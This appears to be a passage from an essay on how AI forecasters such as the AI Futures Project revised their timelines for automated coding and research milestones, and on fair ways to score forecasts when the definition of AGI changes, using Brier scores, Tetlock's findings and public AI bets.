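The group compared its old and new models on a fixed event, the superhuman coder, using Lifland's median inputs. The date moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the group broke down the five years roughly as follows:

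| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Updated inputs, mostly about how quickly AI handles longer tasks | 1 year later |
| Less help from AI with AI research before SC arrives | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year later |

Only 0.6 years of the change came from AI progressing more slowly than expected, measured by the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The old model also failed to allow properly for research getting harder as people use up the easy ideas, and it had a bug in how it calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. With a speed-up of 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at SC, the speed-up halfway there should have been 1.87 times, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the bug alone made the model's SC date about nine months too early.

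Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's because he had never fully trusted the model. In April 2025 he gave 2030 for SC, when two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028. In December he gave mid-2032 for AC. AC is a lower bar than SC, so his timeline for full coding automation lengthened by at least two years. Kokotajlo went from 2028 for SC to late 2029 for AC, so by the same argument his timeline lengthened by at least a year or so.

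Kokotajlo made his change reluctantly. He wrote that the model clashed with his intuition that AC was no more than five years away, but that he was mostly going with the model because his intuitions were probably wrong. The two versions of the December post differ on what he decided. He keeps the model's median in the version on the group's blog, but in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the version on LessWrong, he moves everything back a year, to 2030 for AC and 2031 for SAR. Both versions date his forecast 30 December. The group's later posts use late 2029 for AC, which fits the blog version.

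The model is a weak reason to change a forecast by several years. It has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), and one of them could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle takes less time than the last. Kokotajlo found that assuming every doubling takes the same time, with his other inputs unchanged, would delay AC by five years, to 2034.

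### Earlier again in 2026

In April 2026 both men moved earlier on fixed thresholds:

| | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's AC median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026, with a new condition | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, their medians for TED-AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's in mid-2029 and Lifland's in mid-2033. The AI Futures Project explained that coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought that the length of task AI could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now puts the doubling time at 4 months, and Lifland at 4.5.

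After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task that he thought AI would have to complete, at 80% reliability, to count as an AC. The threshold fell from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the change moves the forecast roughly six months earlier, or less if the doublings speed up. He kept the same definition of AC but changed his belief about which test result would show that AI had met it.

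Nobody knows how long the tasks need to be. Kokotajlo wondered in December whether month-long tasks would be enough or whether they would need to be 100 years long. The difference is ten doublings, which would take more than three years at the April rate. Partly for this reason, the group added two other methods in August, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes those companies' programmers.

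*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple version of the uplift method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling programmers' speed (an uplift of 2), that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model puts the required uplift at 32, but that would add less than four months, so the date depends much less on how one translates AC into a measurement. All three methods in the full model gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident.

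### As fast as is technically feasible

The August medians are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project considers this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. How much this condition shifts the dates depends on how much delay each author had previously allowed for.

Kokotajlo's August forecast gives a 50% chance of AC by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030, if nobody slows AI down. Suppose he had been allowing a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push AC past these dates. His unconditional median would then be the date by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. If his probability is spread evenly between the two dates, that is August 2028, nine months after the conditional median. It would be somewhat sooner if more of the probability falls early in that period. His published median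 moved by only about seven months between April and August, so adding a condition like this could explain the whole revision.

It would matter even more for Lifland, whose forecast reaches a 90% chance of AC only in October 2070. His probability is so spread out that the same 20% could easily move his median by more than a year. The effect should also be larger for TED-AI than for AC, because a later milestone leaves governments more time to act.

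We don't know how much of a slowdown either man had been allowing for. In April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* said that it assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, but also that its final forecasts took account of "geopolitics and macroeconomics", so even that document is ambiguous. If the April 2025 medians did assume no slowdown, they are a fairer comparison for August 2026 than anything in between. Kokotajlo went from 2028 for SC to November 2027 for AC, and Lifland from 2030 to January 2030, so their published dates had almost returned to where they started. Since AC is the easier milestone, though, their actual timelines could still have been somewhat longer than in April 2025.

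### The November update

The group published its latest forecasts on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

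All the authors now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down substantially. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The milestone is the same and the condition is nearly the same, so his timeline shortened by about a year or more in under three months. The authors also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Any author at the upper end of that range again has a median in 2027, as Kokotajlo did from 2022 until January 2025.

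The update's full title, which says that the intelligence explosion will apparently happen "in 2027 After All", invites a comparison with *AI 2027*. TED-AI is the better basis for that comparison, because the headline milestone is now SAR, which is much easier to reach than the SAR of the original scenario. The authors are divided on whether TED-AI will arrive in 2027.

The methods behind the update don't all give 2027 either. The median for SAR is February 2027 when only the model's simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November are kept. Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving.

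The choice between SAR and TED-AI matters most to people who doubt that the first would quickly lead to the second. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, and that its findings don't show how soon an automated AI researcher would produce an AI that matches experts in every other field. That step might require data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect. Someone who accepts this argument could move their SAR forecast up to 2027 without changing their TED-AI forecast.

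Tadepalli also describes the group's forecast for TED-AI as a prediction of "superintelligence in 2027". Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" even for SAR. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as far beyond both, so a headline about "superintelligence in 2027" could refer to SAR, TED-AI or superintelligence as the project defines it.

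## Scoring forecasts whose definition has changed

Nobody could score the headline forecast "superintelligence in 2027". Scoring requires a deadline, a probability, and an event that a neutral judge could say did or didn't happen. This forecast has a deadline but no probability, and it could refer to any of three events.

Decision analysts use a thought experiment called the clairvoyance test to check whether an event is defined clearly enough. An event passes if someone who could see the entire future, but couldn't read minds, could say whether it happened without asking what the forecaster meant. "Human-level AI by 2030" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which human, and at which tasks. Many definitions of AGI fail less obviously, because they concern what AI *could* do and the clairvoyant sees only what happens. If no company ever lets an AI try a surveyor's job, even a complete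 record of the future won't show whether the AI could have done it.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming a test that somebody will run. If they don't, readers have to supply the missing terms, as Ryan Greenblatt did for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common score for probabilities in 1950. Write *p* for the forecast probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

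Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% by a given year scores 0.3², or 0.09, if the judge decides that the event happened, and 0.7², or 0.49, if not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's original version counts the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles all these numbers.)

Under this formula, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it worsens to 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%.

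The judge's decision matters more the further *p* is from 0.5, because the two possible scores, *p*² and (1 − *p*)², differ by |1 − 2*p*|.

| Forecast | Score if it happened | Score if it didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Redefining AGI after the deadline can't improve the score of someone who said 50%, but it can greatly improve the score of someone who said 99%. Sceptics are tempted too, because someone who said 10% gains as much from a strict definition as someone who said 90% gains from a loose one.

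Many AGI forecasts consist only of a median, which is a 50% forecast and so gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event arrives by that date. To score a single forecast usefully, we need another point on the forecaster's probability curve. For instance, in August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030 if nobody slowed AI down. If that condition holds, his forecast will score 0.01 if the Automated Coder arrives by then and 0.81 otherwise.

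### Five rules for one forecaster

Novak, another invented forecaster, gives a 70% chance in 2023 that "human-level AI" will arrive by the end of 2026. By this she means AI that can do "whatever an educated adult can do at a desk". In 2025 she decides that this was a poor definition, and instead gives a 40% chance that AI will outdo top experts at all desk work by the end of 2028.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 AI passes almost any written exam but can't see a month-long project through without help, and that the stricter event still hasn't happened by the end of 2028. A neutral judge reads Novak's 2023 explanation and decides that desk work includes month-long projects, so the first event didn't happen. He admits that someone could reasonably take it to mean exams and short tasks. Here are her scores under five possible rules:

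| Rule | 2023 forecast (70%) | 2025 forecast (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold her to the original definition | 0.49 | Not counted |
| Treat the redefinition as a new forecast and score both | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Score every reasonable reading and report the range | 0.09 to 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Let her interpret her own words | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Discard the ambiguous forecast | No score | 0.16 |

The argument for holding Novak to her original definition is that anyone who relied on her forecast in 2023 relied on that definition. But reading a definition literally can produce silly results. In 1984 a publisher released a book by a simple program called Racter, which Second Thoughts describes as little more than a stunt. A forecast that a computer would write a published book by that year would have counted as correct, even though Racter was probably not the kind of progress the forecaster had in mind.

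A test can also get harder while its wording stays the same. Second Thoughts considered measuring AI by what share of the open requests on public software projects it could resolve. As AI improves, it resolves the requests it can handle, so the share of remaining requests it can resolve will always be close to zero.

The AI Futures Project graded its prediction about public attention to AI using the survey it had chosen, even though it had come to doubt that measure. The survey showed no rise, and the project recorded this as its biggest error, although it thought AI had clearly become more salient.

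Scoring both forecasts compares each probability with the right event, but averaging the scores can be misleading. Novak's average improves from 0.49 to 0.325 just because she made a second forecast, and she could improve it further by adding a dozen forecasts of near-certain events. Switching to a harder event also makes a good score easier to get, since anyone can give a low probability to something very difficult. We should list the scores separately and compare each with other people's scores for the same event.

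Reporting a range of scores is fair to a forecaster whose words have two meanings. But if the event happened under one reading and not the other, a forecast of probability p gets a range of width |1 − 2p|, so the range is widest, and least informative, for the confident forecasters people most want to check. Someone also has to decide which readings are reasonable.

One reason to let Novak interpret her own words is that she may know what she meant better than anyone else. Kokotajlo's explanation of how he had read a Metaculus question in 2018 is useful for this reason. However, the rule also encourages overconfidence when the forecast is made. Suppose that in 2023 Novak saw an 80% chance that AI would meet the loose reading and a 30% chance that it would meet the strict one. If a neutral judge were equally likely to choose either, her honest forecast would be 55%, with an expected score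 of about 0.25. If she could choose the reading herself afterwards, she would do best to announce 80% and insist on the loose one, for an expected score of 0.16.

Discarding an ambiguous forecast saves the judge from inventing a definition, and it is fair when the problem isn't the forecaster's fault. Epoch AI reports that in a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April, so the question had no answer.

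Throwing out a forecast as ambiguous is less fair when the forecaster chose the vague words herself. Suppose she makes ten forecasts at 70% and seven come true, which gives her an average Brier score of 0.21. If she can have the three failures thrown out, her average improves to 0.09.

It seems best to score the old forecast under the old definition and the new forecast under the new one. If the judge finds the old wording ambiguous, they should report the range of scores it allows, and they should decide this before learning what probability the forecaster gave. Discarding a forecast is best kept for questions that outside events have made unanswerable.

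### Which excuses change the event

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years measuring the accuracy of political experts' forecasts. According to LeCompte's review of his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock compared "hedgehogs", who explain the world with one big idea, with "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs changed their minds by only 19% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, and foxes by 59%. When their forecasts succeeded, the figures were 80% for hedgehogs and 60% for foxes.

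Tetlock also catalogued seven defences that experts offered for their failures. The examples here are invented:

| Defence | How it might sound for AGI | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "That isn't what I meant by AGI" | The event |
| It was a close call | "It can do nearly everything" | The threshold for the event |
| The timing was off | "I was right, just early" | The deadline |
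| An unlikely shock intervened | "Nobody foresaw the chip shortage" | The conditions |
| The future is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast technology" | Nothing |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn people too soon" | Nothing |
| It was bad luck | "I did leave a 30% chance of this" | Nothing |

In the first two defences, the forecaster redefines the target event. In the third and fourth, they change other parts of the estimate, which can have the same effect on the score. In the last three, they accept that the forecast missed but argue about what to conclude from it. Bad luck is sometimes the correct explanation, because a forecaster whose 70% forecasts are well calibrated will still miss three times in ten.

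Any of the first four could be a legitimate term if the forecaster had stated it in advance. The AI Futures Project's condition that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, for example, allows for shocks before they happen. It still needs a test for whether it has been met, or the authors could blame almost any delay on a slowdown.

Tetlock's results suggest that lenient scoring would not have brought the worst forecasters level with the better ones. Hedgehogs and foxes were about equally likely to dispute whether events had confirmed their forecasts, so allowing for these disputes didn't close the gap between their scores. Credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs more, but they matched the foxes only when the credit was implausibly large. "AGI" is probably vaguer than most of the political events Tetlock asked about, though, so disputes over wording could matter more for AGI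 forecasts.

Experts also tended to reject the near-miss defence when their rivals used it, though they used it themselves. A forecaster can check her excuse by asking whether she would accept it from someone with the opposite view. Partial credit is more convincing when it keeps the original milestones, as when the AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*.

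Experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they were, which is another reason to prefer a dated record to a forecaster's memory.

### What written terms settle

People who bet on AI have to agree on the terms with someone who wants the opposite result, so the event is often better worded. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that American economic output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and another sceptic, so the bet breaks even on average if the probability of such growth is 20%.

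The written terms, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), name the official data series and measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics some day include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. (Such revisions are common enough. Epoch AI had to change one of its survey's results from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing up the findings.)

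Moll posted the clause about recessions, and MacAskill posted the one about humans. Each closed a loophole that would have hurt his own side. In MacAskill's case, counting AI systems in the population would have lowered output per person. A forecaster who writes a definition alone has no opponent to close such loopholes.

These terms do not require AI to have caused the growth, despite the bet's title, and the parties have not yet chosen the arbiter who would settle a dispute.

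The result of a smaller bet depended on who judged it. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, bet a commenter $100 that AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, including "a fox wearing lipstick" in an astronaut's arms and a farmer with a red basketball in a cathedral. Alexander would win if, given ten attempts at each prompt, AI produced at least one image that was right "in every particular" for three of the five. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander recalls that he announced victory after three months. Readers objected, and professional graders at the data company Surge decided that the AI had succeeded on only one prompt, partly because the basketball looked more orange than red.

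Surge graded newer models in January 2024 and gave them two. Chen explains in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the prompt about a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat was ambiguous, because either the man or the cat could have been wearing the hat. The graders decided it was more likely the cat.

Two images passed, one fewer than the bet required, and confident forecasters scored badly as a result. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the collective forecast was 90% that Edwin Chen, who ran the grading, would declare the bet won that year. That forecast scored 0.81, but would have scored 0.01 if one more image had passed. Prediction markets, which according to Alexander had put the chance at 62%, scored 0.38 instead of 0.14. The verdict therefore changed the score of the 90% forecast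 by more than three times as much as it changed the markets' score.

In 2025 AI got all five prompts right, and the agreed judge, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, ruled that Alexander had won. Gwern accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The ruling settled who owed $100, but Gary Marcus and Alexander still disagreed about whether the bet's written terms were a good test of the skill they cared about. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered that skill. He asked the same model to draw five unusual characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He also pointed out that companies could have trained their models on the bet's prompts, which had been public for years. Alexander had also found a prompt that the model failed on, but he thought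 this showed a limit on how much it could keep track of at once.

The same problem affected a bet about AGI itself. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022) responded to a claim of a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven achievements and bet, at even odds, that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. Their criteria were very detailed. For example, a robot had to unload a dishwasher in less than 120% of the time a person takes and break a dish in fewer than 1% of tests.

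Both men conceded in 2023, more than two years early. Critics had complained from the beginning that the bet didn't test the claim. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no reason to accept an even bet unless they think the listed achievements are considerably more likely than that, and those achievements fell well short of AGI. Barnett saw a "huge gap" between AI doing well on a few benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. Because the bet was about benchmarks, we can't infer from its terms alone how far his date for AGI should have moved.

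Marcus has put several versions of his tests into bets, so we can trace how they changed. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) included the cooking test in the bet they offered Elon Musk. Marcus's December 2024 bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage omitted it. Marcus and Brundage explain in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that they left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. Marcus thus made the concession about physical work for this bet, but did so openly.

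Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. The odds are only a rough guide to his beliefs, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. Unlike the parties to the other two bets, they agreed beforehand on what a win would mean: strong evidence that AI had become general.

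Marcus and Brundage also avoided a problem with Metaculus' weaker AGI question, which requires somebody to run and publish the tests. A task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. The judges may therefore have to decide what an untried system could have done, and they will also have to decide whether a screenplay is "Oscar-caliber". After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage relaxed the task of translating proofs into a form a computer can check, and left one of its limits "TBA".

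*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the terms of the oldest of these bets, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The terms left the detailed rules for a committee to write later. This lets the committee design a sensible test for systems nobody could have imagined in 2002, but its members may know which side each rule favours when they choose it.

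### Who can declare that AGI has arrived

An announcement that AGI has arrived should resolve only forecasts about announcements, such as answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's question about when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. For any other forecast, an announcement is just evidence, and its value depends on what the speaker means by AGI and what they stand to gain. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang didn't define AGI when they made their claims in September 2026, so those claims couldn't resolve Novak's forecast or anyone else's.

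A panel of experts is more trustworthy than a company, but it may be answering a different question from the one the forecaster answered. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that their contract's definition of AGI was unchanged. If the expert panel in their 2025 agreement had applied that definition, its decision would have settled what OpenAI owed Microsoft, but Novak had never forecast when a system would meet that definition.

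People's unfavourable judgements of their own forecasts are more credible than their favourable ones. Alexander announced prematurely in 2022 that he had won his bet, whereas Barnett lost money by conceding. Dario Amodei's denial in February 2026 that AGI had arrived is credible because it was also unfavourable to his own forecast.

### Scoring the revisions

Accuracy is measured for each forecast, and a forecaster's revisions have to be assessed separately. If she revises often, her definition may be drifting, she may be responding to evidence, or her opinions may be noisy. Only a series of forecasts about one fixed event can show whether she is responding to evidence or her opinions are noisy.

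Greenblatt's probabilities for the full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 are such a series, going from 25% to 15% and then to 26%. If it doesn't happen, the three forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.07, and his move to 15% will look wise. If it does, the scores will be 0.56, 0.72 and 0.55, and the move will look like a mistake.

We can also check for noise before the deadline. A coherent forecaster can't expect her own probability to rise, since she would already have raised it. Her future changes are therefore uncorrelated, and the expected sum of their squares, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her first forecast. For Greenblatt, this is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The squares of his two revisions so far add up to 0.10² + 0.11², or 0.022, about an eighth of that total. By this measure he hasn't been changing his mind too much,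 although he is about as uncertain as when he started. A long series of changes that never reduced his uncertainty would suggest noise, but two are far too few to judge.

Frequent small changes can be a good sign. *Small steps to accuracy: incremental belief updaters are better forecasters* is the title of a 2020 paper by Tetlock and his colleagues, listed in his CV (Tetlock 2021). This is some reason not to mock people who often adjust their AGI dates, as long as the dates are for the same event. If the definition is changing too, the small adjustments could reflect that change instead of better forecasting.

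### Recording a change of definition

A forecaster might object that strict rules punish people for improving a bad concept. Novak noticed before the deadline that her 2023 definition was poor and replaced it. If we hold her to the old wording, other forecasters may learn to keep bad definitions, or never to write one down.

This objection isn't serious, because she doesn't have to choose between the definitions. On the day she changed hers, she could have added, "For what I meant in 2023, I'd now say 45% by the end of 2026." Under the judge's reading, that forecast scores 0.20, compared with 0.49 for her original, so she gets credit for correcting her belief as well as her definition. Readers also learn how much of the change in her forecast came from her belief and how much from her definition. If the old concept is too muddled for her to give it a probability, she can give one for each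 of its two most natural readings.

The sentence takes a minute to write on the day, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it years later. A full record of a revision needs only a little more:

1. Copy out the old forecast word for word, with its date, probability, deadline and conditions.
2. Write the new definition next to it, and state whether it is harder to meet, easier, or neither.
3. Give probabilities for both events, on the same day and for the same two or three deadlines. Include at least one that is well away from 50%.
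4. List the conditions on each forecast and how a reader could tell whether they held.
5. Name the data or the judge that will decide each event, and a replacement in case the first choice disappears.
6. Explain in a sentence or two why the definition changed.
7. Keep the old forecast public, and score it when its deadline comes.
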